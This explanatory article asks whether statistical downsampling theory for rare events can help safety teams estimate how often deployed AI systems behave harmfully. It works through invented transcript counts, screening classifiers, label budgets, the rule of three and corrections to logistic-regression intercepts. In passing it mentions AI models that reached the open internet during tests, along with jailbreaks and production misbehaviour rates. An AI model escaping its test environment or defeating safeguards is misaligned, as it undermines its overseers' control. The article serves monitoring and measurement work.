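# Can the theory of rare-event downsampling help estimate how often AI systems behave dangerously?

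## The question and the statistics needed to answer it

Downsampling is a way to fit statistical models to data in which one outcome is much rarer than the other. The modeller keeps every record of the rare outcome and a random fraction of the common one, then corrects the fitted model for the records left out. Online advertisers depend on it because usually fewer than one ad view in a thousand leads to a purchase or a sign-up. In *Optimal Downsampling for Imbalanced Classification with Generalized Linear Models*, Chen, Blanchet and colleagues (2024) worked out how large the retained fraction should be.

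A team that monitors a deployed AI system has a problem that looks similar. It wants to know how often the system behaves dangerously, but harmful outputs are rare, and a person usually has to read an output to tell whether it is harmful. The team can read only a small fraction of what the system produces. Whether the theory of downsampling can help depends on what the team wants to estimate and what it knows before it starts.

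### A safety team with 5,000 labels

In an invented example, a company's AI system produced 10 million transcripts last month, each the full record of one conversation or task. Of these, 1,000 (1 in 10,000) contain the harmful behaviour that the safety team wants to count. The team can pay for 5,000 labels. A label is a trusted judgement, usually a human reader's, on whether a transcript is positive (contains the behaviour) or negative (does not). The team also has a screen, a cheap automatic classifier that runs on every transcript. The screen flags 50,000 transcripts, including 800 of the 1,000 positives, so its recall, the share of positives that it catches, is 80%. Only 1.6% of the flagged transcripts are positive. The team knows the total number of transcripts, the number flagged and the number of labels it can buy, but it does not know how many positives there are or how many of them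 the screen caught.

The invented rate of 1 in 10,000 is close to real ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of ChatGPT messages, or 1 in 10,000, though this figure describes users' behaviour rather than the model's, as in the example. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025, looked for conversations that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting their picture of reality. Each of its three kinds of severe case occurred in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. For misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models in production, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 100 per 100,000 turns, which includes the invented rate (10 per 100,000).

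Rates this low matter because AI systems handle so many queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query produces about one harmful output daily. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, *Who's in Charge?* estimates that about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion.

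There are also too many transcripts for people to read them all. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during tests. An automatic first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A person reading one of those every minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 52 years. Social media companies face the same problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes it at Pinterest, where violations are rare, human review is costly, and user reports miss much of the harm because some people do not report content they went looking for.

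The *rate*, or prevalence, is the share of transcripts in a stated population and period that are positive. The population must be stated because the rate depends on what is counted. OpenAI's estimate for signs of psychosis or mania is 0.01% of messages but 0.07% of the users active in a given week, a sevenfold difference that comes from the denominator alone. Dobi and colleagues count views, so a violating post that a million people saw counts a million times as much as one that one person saw. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because changing how testers elicit the behaviour, the scoring rule or the sampling protocol changes the rate even when the model stays the same. In the invented example, the population is last month's 10 million transcripts, each counted once.

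### What makes harm likelier, and how common it is

Two questions about those transcripts are easy to run together. A team may ask which features of a transcript raise the odds of harm, such as its length, its subject or the system's use of tools. Or it may ask how many of the 10 million are harmful. A logistic model has a separate parameter for each concern. If $p$ is the probability that a transcript with feature $x$ is positive, the model is

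$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x .$$

The left side is the log odds. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the log odds for a transcript with $x = 0$, and the slope $\beta_1$ is the change in log odds when $x$ goes up by one.

Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the system used software tools in 2 million of the 10 million transcripts, and that 600 of the 1,000 positives came from those 2 million. The rate is then 3 in 10,000 with tools and 0.5 in 10,000 without. Let $x$ be 1 for transcripts with tool use and 0 for the rest. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal at rates this low, so the intercept is $\ln(0.00005) \approx -9.90$. The slope is $\ln(3/0.5) = \ln 6 \approx 1.79$, which means the odds of harm are six times as high with tool use as without it.

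If harm were ten times as common in both groups, the slope would still be 1.79, but the intercept would rise to −7.60 and the company would have 10,000 harmful transcripts instead of 1,000. A team therefore could not tell these two months apart from the slope alone, even if it knew the slope exactly.

Wang (2020) used the same separation in the simulations for *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, holding the slope at 1 and lowering the intercept from −4.39 to −9.24. This reduced the event rate from 2% to 0.016%. The paper gives the everyday example of phone calls while driving, which may raise the chance of an accident even though accidents remain rare.

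The overall rate also depends on the mix of transcripts. If a fifth of them involve tools, the rate is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 in 10,000. If that share doubled and both parameters stayed the same, the rate would be 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 in 10,000.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, point out that scholars who fit logistic regression models normally want the probability of an event, not the raw coefficients, and that this probability requires good estimates of both the slope and the intercept. Their main example is a data set of 303,814 pairs of countries, each observed for one year, of which 1,042 were at war. King and Zeng could treat the share of positives as known because lists of wars exist, but the safety team has no comparable list of dangerous behavior.

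### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a recipe that turns a labelled sample into a number. Its *bias* is the average of that number over all the samples the team might have drawn, minus the truth. Its *variance* is the average squared distance between the number and its own average, and the square root of the variance is the *standard error*. *Mean squared error* adds the two kinds of failure together:

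$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

A biased estimate can have a smaller mean squared error than an unbiased one. Suppose the team can label 50,000 transcripts, ten times as many as before. If it labels every transcript that the screen flagged, it will find 800 positives and report a rate of 800 in 10 million, or 0.8 in 10,000. In units of 1 in 10,000, the bias is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The variance is 0 because nothing is sampled at random, so the mean squared error is 0.04. If the team instead labels 50,000 transcripts drawn at random, the bias is 0, but the number of positives varies around an average of 5. The variance of the estimated rate is then 0.2, and so is the mean squared error.

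On these numbers, the biased recipe's mean squared error is a fifth of the random sample's. But the team cannot calculate the bias of −0.2, because nobody has looked for the 200 positives that the screen missed. If the screen had caught only 400 of the 1,000, the bias would be −0.6 and the mean squared error 0.36, worse than the random sample's, and the team could not detect this from the labels on the flagged transcripts. With a random sample, the team could at least estimate the imprecision from the sample itself.

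### What 5,000 random labels find

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of selection, and the estimated rate is the number of positives found divided by the number of labels. This estimator is unbiased. With 5,000 labels and a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the sample contains 0.5 positives on average. The chance of drawing 5,000 negatives in a row, and so finding no positives, is $(1-0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.61$.

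| Positives in the sample | Chance | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0 |
| 1 | 30% | 2 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 8% | 4 in 10,000 |
| 3 or more | 1% | 6 in 10,000 or higher |

No row shows the true rate of 1 in 10,000, because the estimate equals that rate only when averaged across all possible samples. The team will most likely report zero, and otherwise it will overstate the rate by a factor of two or more.

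The standard error puts a figure on this. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ labels it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

The product $np$ is the expected number of positives in the sample, so precision depends almost entirely on how many positives the team finds. With 0.5 expected positives, the relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$, or 141%. Reducing it to 20% requires 25 expected positives. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 250,000 labels, which is fifty times the budget and would take more than 8,000 hours at two minutes a label. Halving the error to 10% would require about a million labels.

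OpenAI used at least about 200,000 conversations per model to estimate how often several recent models misbehave in production. For a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a sample of that size would contain about 20 positives, giving a relative standard error of about 22%. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compared its own method with plain counting on much smaller samples of 1,024 outputs per target, and the plain count often found no failures, so it could give only an upper limit on the rate. Wang writes that sampling "will not work without looking at responses", meaning the outcomes themselves, because a sample drawn without them will probably miss the rare cases.

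### When the sample contains no positives

An empty sample still says something about the rate. It makes high rates implausible, and a short calculation shows how high. Suppose the team labels $n$ random transcripts and every one is negative. If the true rate were $p$, the chance of that would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00 .$$

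For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. This is the *rule of three*. With 5,000 labels the bound is 3/5,000, or 6 in 10,000, six times the true rate. The team could say with 95% confidence that last month held no more than about 6,000 harmful transcripts, when it held 1,000. (Some statisticians split the 5% between the two ends of an interval, and then the numerator is about 3.7.)

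The rule came into AI testing from medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications for their new keyhole operations. The usual confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails when there are no positives, because the estimate and its standard error are both zero and so the interval has no width. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the same warning through emergency medicine, where Jovanovic and Zalenski advised exact binomial intervals in 1997, and reliability engineering. Exact intervals don't understate the uncertainty, but they are very wide. If the team's 5,000 labels include one positive, the 95% interval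 runs from about 0.05 to about 11 in 10,000.

Kaur applies this reasoning to safety tests on AI models. Small tests can detect common harms. If a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of a clean result, with no misbehavior observed, below 5%. The rule of three gives nearly the same number (3/0.01 = 300). For rare harms, a clean result is weak evidence. Kaur takes a benchmark of 520 prompts and compares harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A clean result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower, and a ratio of 1 would mean it provided no evidence for either rate.

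The safety team is in almost the same position, since 520 prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 5,000 labels at 1 in 10,000 both give about half a positive on average. If the team began by giving even odds to rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, finding no positives would change the probabilities to 44% and 56%, while finding one would change them to 61% and 39%. Kaur's calculation has to assume that prompts behave like independent trials, which is doubtful for a hand-picked benchmark. Random sampling gives the safety team roughly that independence, even if a single user was responsible for half of the harmful transcripts, as long as the team is estimating last month's rate and not forecasting next month's.

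Downsampling looks like a solution. Wang proved for logistic models that nearly all the information about the parameters is in the positives, so a modeller who keeps every positive can discard most of the negatives with little or no loss of precision. With the invented numbers, all 1,000 positives and a random 4,000 of the 9,999,000 negatives would use exactly the budget of 5,000 labels.

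## Theory when every label is already known

Suppose somebody had already read all 10 million transcripts in the invented example and marked the 1,000 positives. Fitting a logistic model would then require only computing time, and discarding negatives would save most of it. How many negatives can a modeller discard before the estimates become noticeably worse?

### Precision depends on the number of positives

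Textbook theory for logistic regression assumes that the intercept and slopes stay fixed as the data set grows. Positives then make up a constant share of the records, and standard errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of records. Wang points out that King and Zeng's corrections for bias in rare-event coefficients and probabilities relied on this assumption, which fits poorly when positives are a tiny share of a very large data set.

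Wang instead let the intercept $\beta_0$ fall towards minus infinity as $n$ grows, with the slopes fixed. The share of positives goes to zero, but slowly enough that their number, $n_1$, still goes to infinity. As Chen and colleagues explain of their own version, the limit is a device for deriving approximations that work on one fixed data set. Using it doesn't assume that a company's transcripts become safer as more of them accumulate.

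The theory assumes fixed slopes, so a feature can multiply the odds of a positive but cannot make positives common. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) gives an example where this assumption fails. COVID-19 infection was rare in the whole population but common among people who lived with an infected person. The assumption would also fail if a jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a system's safeguards) nearly always worked.

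The main result comes from adding up information, the quantity whose inverse gives the variance of the estimates. In a logistic model, a record with probability $p_i$ of being positive contributes $p_i(1-p_i)$, multiplied by a term that depends on its features. When $p_i$ is tiny, $p_i(1-p_i)$ is almost exactly $p_i$, and the sum of the $p_i$ is the expected number of positives. With $z_i = (1, x_i)^T$,

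$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^T \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,z_i z_i^T \;\approx\; n_1\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[z z^T \mid y=1\right].$$

Wang's first theorem is that the estimation error, multiplied by $\sqrt{n_1}$, converges to a normal distribution whose variance does not depend on the total number of records, $n$.

The tool-use example shows how little the negatives matter. With one yes-or-no feature, the variance of the estimated slope is the sum of one over each of the four counts:

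$$\frac{1}{600}+\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{1{,}999{,}400}+\frac{1}{7{,}999{,}600} \approx 0.00417 .$$

The slope is 1.79, with a standard error of about 0.065. The last two terms, which come from almost 10 million negatives, account for about 0.015% of the variance.

Wang checked the theorem on simulated data sets that grew from 1,000 records with about 20 positives to a million records with about 160. The mean squared error of the estimated slope fell ninefold, from 0.061 to 0.0067, which is much closer to the eightfold rise in positives than to the thousandfold rise in records.

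### Discarding negatives

Now let the modeller keep every positive and $k$ negatives per positive. If the features have no effect on the odds, Wang's formulas reduce to

$$\text{variance after downsampling} = \left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)\times \text{variance with all the data}.$$

This is because estimating a slope means comparing the features of positives and negatives, and both groups add sampling noise. In the full data, the negatives are so numerous that their noise is negligible. After downsampling, there are only $k$ times as many negatives as positives, so the negatives add $1/k$ as much noise as the positives.

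Keeping one negative per positive doubles the variance, while keeping four raises it by 25%, ten by 10% and 100 by 1%. For the invented transcripts, 100 per positive means keeping 100,000 negatives and discarding the other 99%.

Features that do affect the odds change the figures somewhat. If the modeller keeps 4,000 negatives, about 800 of them will involve tools, and the variance of the slope becomes

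$$\frac{1}{600}+\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{800}+\frac{1}{3{,}200} \approx 0.00573,$$

which is 37% higher than with all the data. The increase exceeds 25% because tool use is three times as common among the positives as among the negatives, so the 600 positives with tools have only 800 negatives to stand against. Even so, the standard error rises only from 0.065 to 0.076.

In general, the loss disappears in Wang's limit if the ratio of kept negatives to positives grows without bound. In practice, a moderate ratio is enough. Wang simulated 1,000 datasets, each with 100,000 records and about 400 positives. Keeping 0.5% of the negatives, or roughly one per positive, clearly increased the error. Keeping more than 10%, or about 25 per positive, gave almost the same error as using the full data.

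Some modellers balance their data by copying the positives instead. Copies contain no new information, and they add noise if the number of copies varies at random. Wang's scheme, which adds an average of $\lambda$ copies of each positive, multiplies the variance of a weighted estimate by $1+\lambda/(1+\lambda)^2$. With an average of one extra copy per positive, the variance rises by 25%.

### Two corrections for the missing negatives

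A downsample makes positives look far too common, and the modeller has to undo this. If each negative survives with probability $\alpha$, the odds of a positive among the surviving records are $1/\alpha$ times the original odds:

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(y=1\mid x,\ \text{kept})}{\Pr(y=0\mid x,\ \text{kept})} = \beta_0+\beta_1x-\ln\alpha .$$

Downsampling the negatives leaves the slope unchanged but makes the intercept too high by $-\ln\alpha$. If 4,000 of the 9,999,000 negatives are kept, $\alpha$ is about 0.0004 and $-\ln\alpha$ is about 7.82. A model fitted to the 5,000 kept records would have an intercept near −2.08 instead of −9.90. It would put the chance of harm in a transcript without tools at 1 in 9, when the true chance is 1 in 20,000.

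One way to remove the bias is to fit the model without weights and then add $\ln\alpha$ to the intercept. Another is inverse-probability weighting, which counts each kept negative $1/\alpha$ times, here about 2,500. When the features have no effect, both methods have the variance factor $1+1/k$. Wang proved that, if the logistic model is correct, the corrected unweighted estimator never has a larger variance than the weighted one.

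The two estimators coincide when there is a single yes-or-no feature, but differ when features vary continuously. In the continuous case, a few of the kept negatives will look much like positives. Weighting counts each of these 2,500 times, which magnifies the effect of chance in which ones were kept. In Wang's simulations, the unweighted estimator was more precise when $\alpha$ was small, and the gap closed as $\alpha$ rose.

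Weighting has an advantage when the logistic model is wrong. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, note that the weighted log likelihood equals the full-data log likelihood on average. A weighted fit therefore estimates the same curve as a fit to the full data, even if no logistic curve is exactly right. An unweighted fit estimates the best curve for the downsample's artificial mix of rare and common cases, which may be different.

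Li and colleagues also found a setting where weighting was more precise. They copied all the positives to each of several computers, divided the negatives among the computers, and averaged the estimates. The average of the weighted estimates was as precise as a fit to the full data, because the computers used every negative between them and the noise from dividing the negatives cancelled. The average of the unweighted estimates was less precise than the full-data fit when each computer had too few negatives.

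### Choosing which negatives to keep

Random selection treats all negatives alike, but some are more useful than others. A transcript that any model would recognise as harmless helps little in locating the boundary between harmful and harmless. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2014) used a rough first model, called a pilot, to favour records whose outcome was surprising given their features, then adjusted the fitted parameters to correct for the selection.

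Wang and colleagues worked out the best selection for the case in which the modeller keeps every positive. For the weighted estimator, the optimal chance of keeping a negative with features $x$ is proportional to

$$p(x)\,\left\lVert M^{-1}\dot g(x)\right\rVert .$$

Here $p(x)$ is the model's probability that a record with features $x$ is positive. The second factor measures how strongly such a record can move the estimates. In it, $\dot g$ is the gradient of the log odds with respect to the parameters, and $M$ is the information matrix for rare events. The modeller should therefore keep the negatives that look most like positives. Both factors depend on the unknown parameters, so the modeller has to estimate them from a pilot. If the gradient is hard to compute, the modeller can use $p(x)$ alone.

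Weighting suits this scheme poorly because it gives the least weight to the negatives that the modeller most wanted to keep. Wang and colleagues instead corrected the log odds for each record. If a negative with features $x$ survives with probability $\pi(x)$, the log odds in the sample are the original log odds minus $\ln\pi(x)$, and the modeller includes that term in the likelihood. The method also works when the log odds come from a neural network. Wang and colleagues proved that it has the smallest variance in a broad class of estimators that includes the weighted one.

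They first tested it on simulated data with half a million records and one positive for every 400 negatives. Keeping 2% of the negatives, about eight per positive, gave estimates nearly as precise as those from the full data. The estimator also performed well when they deliberately distorted the pilot.

The larger test used a month of advertising data from ByteDance, where two of the three authors worked. The data held more than 300 billion records, with about one click for every 80 non-clicks. Because of storage limits, the team discarded 80% of the non-clicks at random before the test. A neural network turned 299 kinds of input into 256 features, and a logistic model used these to predict clicks. When the sample contained more non-clicks than clicks, favoring non-clicks that resembled clicks gave clearly better predictions than choosing non-clicks at random. The advantage was smaller when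 clicks outnumbered non-clicks. The corrected likelihood did better than weighting in both cases. Predictions were best when every non-click had a moderate minimum chance of selection, so that the sample also included some non-clicks that were easy to tell from clicks.

That test measured success by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative. Adding a constant to the intercept does not change this area. The test is therefore good evidence, on a scale that few studies match, that the method preserves the ranking of records, but it is no evidence about whether the estimated rate is accurate.

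Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later showed, in *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, that the selection rule's optimal probabilities depend on the units of the features. Measuring one feature in different units changes which negatives the rule selects, and with some choices of unit in their simulations, the rule did no better than random selection. Their replacement rule minimises prediction error, which does not depend on units.

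Random downsampling can also miss rare features. If only 100 of the 10 million transcripts involved some unusual tool, a random sample of 4,000 negatives would have about a 4% chance of including any of them, and the model could learn almost nothing about that tool. *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression* (2026) recommends keeping all the positives and choosing negatives to preserve rare features.

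### The likelihood of a downsample

Chen and colleagues returned to random selection of negatives and set out to find the best value of $\alpha$. Their model covers more than logistic regression. Each record has a hidden score $Z$ with cumulative distribution $F$, and the record is positive if the score exceeds a threshold:

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid x)=\Pr(Z>\tau+\theta^T x)=1-F(\tau+\theta^T x).$$

Positives become rarer as $\tau$ rises. In the logistic case the probability is $1/(1+e^{\tau+\theta^T x})$, so $\tau$ is the earlier intercept with its sign reversed, and $\theta$ is the slope with its sign reversed. Chen and colleagues treat $\tau$ as known and estimate only $\theta$. (A safety team does not know $\tau$.)

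Let $\mu(x)$ be the distribution of features in the full data. A random record survives downsampling if it is positive, or if it is negative and the modeller happens to keep it. The overall chance of survival is

$$S(\theta)=\int\left[1-(1-\alpha)F(\tau+\theta^T x)\right]\mu(x)\,dx .$$

Dividing by $S(\theta)$ turns the surviving records into a proper probability distribution, so a kept record with label $y$ and features $x$ contributes

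$$y\ln\left[1-F(\tau+\theta^T x)\right]+(1-y)\ln\left[\alpha F(\tau+\theta^T x)\right]-\ln S(\theta)$$

to the log likelihood, apart from a term that does not involve $\theta$. Wang's corrected estimator uses only the chance of each label given the features. This fuller likelihood also uses the features that turn up in the downsample, which carry extra information about $\theta$ when $\tau$ is known.

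The obstacle is $S(\theta)$, since computing it requires the feature distribution of the whole data set, and avoiding work on the whole data set was the purpose of downsampling. Chen and colleagues replace the integral with an average over the $N$ kept records:

$$\hat S(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-\alpha)F(\tau+\theta^T \tilde x_i)\right],$$

where $\tilde x_i$ are the features of the kept records. Maximising the likelihood with $\hat S$ in place of $S$ gives their pseudo maximum likelihood estimator. They justify the substitution by letting $\tau$ go to infinity, and warn that the estimator may not be consistent, meaning that it may not converge on the truth, when $\tau$ stays finite. The substitution is accurate when negatives make up nearly all of the downsample, because the kept records then have almost the same mix of features as the full data.

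Chen and colleagues' first theorem gives the estimator's variance. For logistic regression it is approximately $V^{-1}$ divided by $n/(1+e^{\tau})$, with

$$V=\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\theta^T X}XX^T\right]-c\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\theta^T X}X\right]\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{-\theta^T X}X^T\right],\qquad c=\lim\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{\alpha(1+e^{\tau})}.$$

The first term of $V$ is the information in the full data, and the second is the information that downsampling removes. If $\alpha$ is far larger than the share of positives, $c$ is zero and downsampling loses no information, which agrees with Wang's result. If $\alpha$ is too small, the second term outweighs the first and the theorem no longer applies.

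### The optimal downsampling rate

If precision were the only aim, the best $\alpha$ would be 1. Chen and colleagues therefore also account for computation, which they assume is proportional to the number of records kept, and minimise computation multiplied by variance. The product follows from fixing the total computation, since halving the computation per original record lets the modeller process twice as many original records, which halves the variance.

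The factor $1+1/k$ gives a quick version of the calculation. With $k$ negatives per positive, cost is proportional to $1+k$ and variance to $1+1/k$, so the product is

$$(1+k)\left(1+\frac1k\right)=2+k+\frac1k ,$$

which is smallest at $k=1$. Equal numbers of positives and negatives, a common rule of thumb, are optimal in this simple case even though they double the variance, because the modeller spends the savings on more data. That makes sense for an advertiser with an endless supply of records whose outcomes arrive free. A team with one month of transcripts cannot obtain more of them, and would do better to keep as many negatives as its computers can handle.

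For logistic regression with their own estimator, Chen and colleagues obtain

$$\alpha^*=\frac{2}{1+e^{\tau}}\cdot\frac{b^T b}{\operatorname{tr}(A)} .$$

Here $A$ is the first term of $V$, the vector $b$ is the average of $e^{-\theta^T X}X$ over the full data, and tr is the trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). With a single feature, $A$ and $b$ are numbers and the second fraction is $b^2/A$.

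One of their simulations has $n=100{,}000$ records, one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\theta=0.5$ and $\tau=10$. The share of positives is 0.0000357, so a data set contains about 3.6 positives on average. With $b\approx0.361$ and $A\approx0.230$, the formula gives $\alpha^*\approx0.000051$, so the modeller would keep about 5 of the roughly 100,000 negatives.

The proof of this formula contains an error. Setting the derivative of cost times variance to zero produces a term proportional to $p_1/\alpha$, where $p_1$ is the share of positives. The proof drops this term as negligible, but at the optimum, $\alpha$ is about as small as $p_1$, so the term is not negligible. Keeping it raises the answer from about 5.1 negatives to about 6.5. Neither figure is exact, because the variance formula is reliable only when $\alpha$ is much larger than $p_1$.

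### Tests of the estimator

Chen and colleagues compared their estimator with the weighted and conditional estimators. The conditional estimator is Wang's corrected approach with the intercept known. They drew 500 data sets of 100,000 records for each of four values of $\tau$ and tried values of $\alpha$ close to the share of positives.

| $\tau$ | Share of positives | Expected positives | Lower mean squared error |
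|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0036% | 3.6 | Pseudo maximum likelihood |
| 9.8 | 0.0044% | 4.4 | Pseudo maximum likelihood |
| 6 | 0.19% | 190 | Weighted and conditional |
| 5 | 0.53% | 530 | Weighted and conditional |

Chen and colleagues take this as confirmation that their estimator suits rare events. But every data set had the same number of records, so those with the smallest share of positives also had very few positives. At $\tau=10$ the theoretical standard error of $\theta$ is about 0.98 even with all 100,000 records, almost twice the true value of 0.5. Such data contain little information about $\theta$, and an estimator that is biased but varies less can easily have the lowest mean squared error. A test with several hundred positives at a share of 0.0036%, which would need about 10 million records, would show whether the estimator does well because positives are a small share of the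 records or because there are few of them.

In the same simulations, the curve of cost times variance became sharper as positives became rarer. Choosing the wrong $\alpha$ therefore increases cost times variance most when positives are rarest, which is the case Chen and colleagues designed the method for.

Chen and colleagues also used five public data sets from the UCI repository, a standard collection for testing machine learning. Positives were rarest in a data set on abalone, with 1 for every 130 negatives, and most common in one on *E. coli* proteins, with 1 for every 8.6. They set $\tau$ from the share of positives and split each data set 500 times into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They measured log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. Their estimator had lower log loss than the weighted one. A loss function based on their estimator also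 improved small neural networks on three of the data sets.

These results are encouraging, but the theory does not easily explain them. Positives made up between 0.8% and 10% of the records, a larger share than in the simulations where the pseudo maximum likelihood estimator performed worse. That estimator also still performed better on two data sets when Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to a range of smaller values. Since the share of positives does not determine the true intercept on its own, both estimators were probably using a wrong value of $\tau$, and the comparison may show which is less affected by that error. The UCI tests did not include the conditional estimator.

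### Where bias comes in

The weighted and the corrected unweighted estimators are both consistent if the model is correct, whatever fixed fraction of negatives the modeller keeps. A lower $\alpha$ increases the variance and reduces the computing needed, but the bias stays close to zero as long as there are plenty of positives. For these estimators, choosing $\alpha$ therefore does not involve a trade-off between bias and variance, unlike choosing between labelling only flagged transcripts and labelling at random.

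Omitting the correction causes bias. If the modeller estimates the intercept freely but forgets to add $\ln\alpha$, the predicted probabilities are wrong but the slopes are unaffected. The error is worse if the modeller fixes the intercept at its known value and fits the downsample without a correction. In the tool-use example, the intercept would stay at −9.90, so the model could fit the inflated share of positives among transcripts with tools only by raising the slope. The slope would be about 9.62 instead of 1.79, and tool use would appear to multiply the odds of harm by about 15,000 instead of 6.

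Some practitioners fit a model in this way and then recalibrate its scores with a function that changes the scores but keeps their order. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot always correct the error. With several features, the distorted slopes can give the same score to two records whose true probabilities differ, and any recalibration will still assign both records the same probability.

Their own estimator introduces bias through the approximation $\hat S$. Take the 5,000 kept transcripts again, and suppose that the modeller knows the rate without tools, $q_0=0.00005$, and wants the rate with tools, $q$. The downsample contains 1,400 transcripts with tools and 3,600 without, and maximising the pseudo likelihood leads to

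$$\frac{600}{q}\approx\frac{5{,}000\times1{,}400}{1{,}400\,(q+\alpha)+3{,}600\,(q_0+\alpha)} .$$

The solution is about 2.1 in 10,000, but the true rate is 3 in 10,000. The error arises because $\hat S$ uses the mix of kept transcripts, 28% of which involve tools, when only 20% of all transcripts do. Using the true mix gives exactly 3 in 10,000. Making positives rarer would not reduce the error if the modeller still kept four negatives for each positive, although Chen and colleagues' theorem implies that the error should vanish. Keeping 100 negatives per positive would bring the estimate to about 2.9 in 10,000.

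All of these corrections use $\alpha$, the fraction of negatives kept. The modeller can choose $\alpha$ and keep every positive only because the labels are known before downsampling.

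## Theory when each label must be paid for

The safety team in the invented example has no labels, so it must find all 1,000 positives before it can keep them. To be sure of finding them all, it would have to read all 10 million transcripts, which would take about 333,000 hours at two minutes each. It would then know the rate from counting, 1,000 out of 10 million, and would not need a model to estimate it.

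### Positives are the expensive part

In *Optimal Sampling for Generalized Linear Models under Measurement Constraints*, Zhang, Ning and Ruppert (2020) study data in which every record's features are available but outcomes are costly to measure. They point out that many published sampling methods assume known outcomes, as the downsampling theorems do, and so cannot handle such data.

King and Zeng recommend collecting every positive and no more than roughly two to five times as many negatives. This is good advice for someone who can choose positives and negatives directly, such as a scholar with a list of wars. The safety team doesn't know whether a transcript is positive until it has paid for the label. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the team must label 10,000 random transcripts on average to find one positive. Finding one takes about 62 labels among the 50,000 transcripts that the screen flagged,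 and about 50,000 labels among the other 9.95 million.

Negatives, on the other hand, take almost no work to label. A random 4,000 transcripts contain 0.4 positives on average, so the team could treat them all as negatives without reading any. King and Zeng mention a study of war that used such "contaminated controls", drawn from the whole population instead of only from the peaceful cases. With harm this rare, the contamination hardly matters. Downsampling therefore saves the team little work, because it reduces the number of negatives to label.

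The team might collect positives from elsewhere, such as user complaints. King and Zeng warn about this with the example of a researcher who compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients have cancer, but they also sought care, found the right specialist and had the right tests, so the comparison mixes the causes of cancer with the causes of getting a diagnosis. Comparing reported transcripts with random ones would similarly mix the causes of harm with the causes of complaining.

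### Why a downsample cannot reveal the rate

Even with a perfect random sample of positives, a team would not know the rate of harm. In the tool-use example, one invented month has 1,000 harmful transcripts and the other has 10,000, and tool use multiplies the odds of harm by six in both. Suppose the team receives 1,000 random positives and 4,000 random negatives from one of these months, without being told which. About 60% of the positives and 20% of the negatives involve tools in either month, so the team cannot tell from the 5,000 records which month they came from.

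The algebra shows what is missing. If the sample contains a fraction $\alpha_1$ of the month's positives and a fraction $\alpha_0$ of its negatives, the log odds in the sample are

$$\beta_0+\beta_1x+\ln\frac{\alpha_1}{\alpha_0}.$$

A fitted model recovers the slope $\beta_1$, but only the sum of $\beta_0$ and the last term. That sum is −2.08 both in the month with 1,000 positives (−9.90 + 7.82) and in the month with 10,000 (−7.60 + 5.52).

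King and Zeng's correction for the intercept requires the missing quantity as an input. If $s$ is the share of positives in the sample and $p$ is the share in the population, the corrected intercept is

$$\hat\beta_0-\ln\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}\right].$$

But $p$ is the rate the team wants to estimate. King and Zeng suggest taking it from census data, or from a random sample in which researchers record only the outcome. For the safety team, such a sample would be the 5,000 random labels, which probably contain no positives. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the intercept as known.

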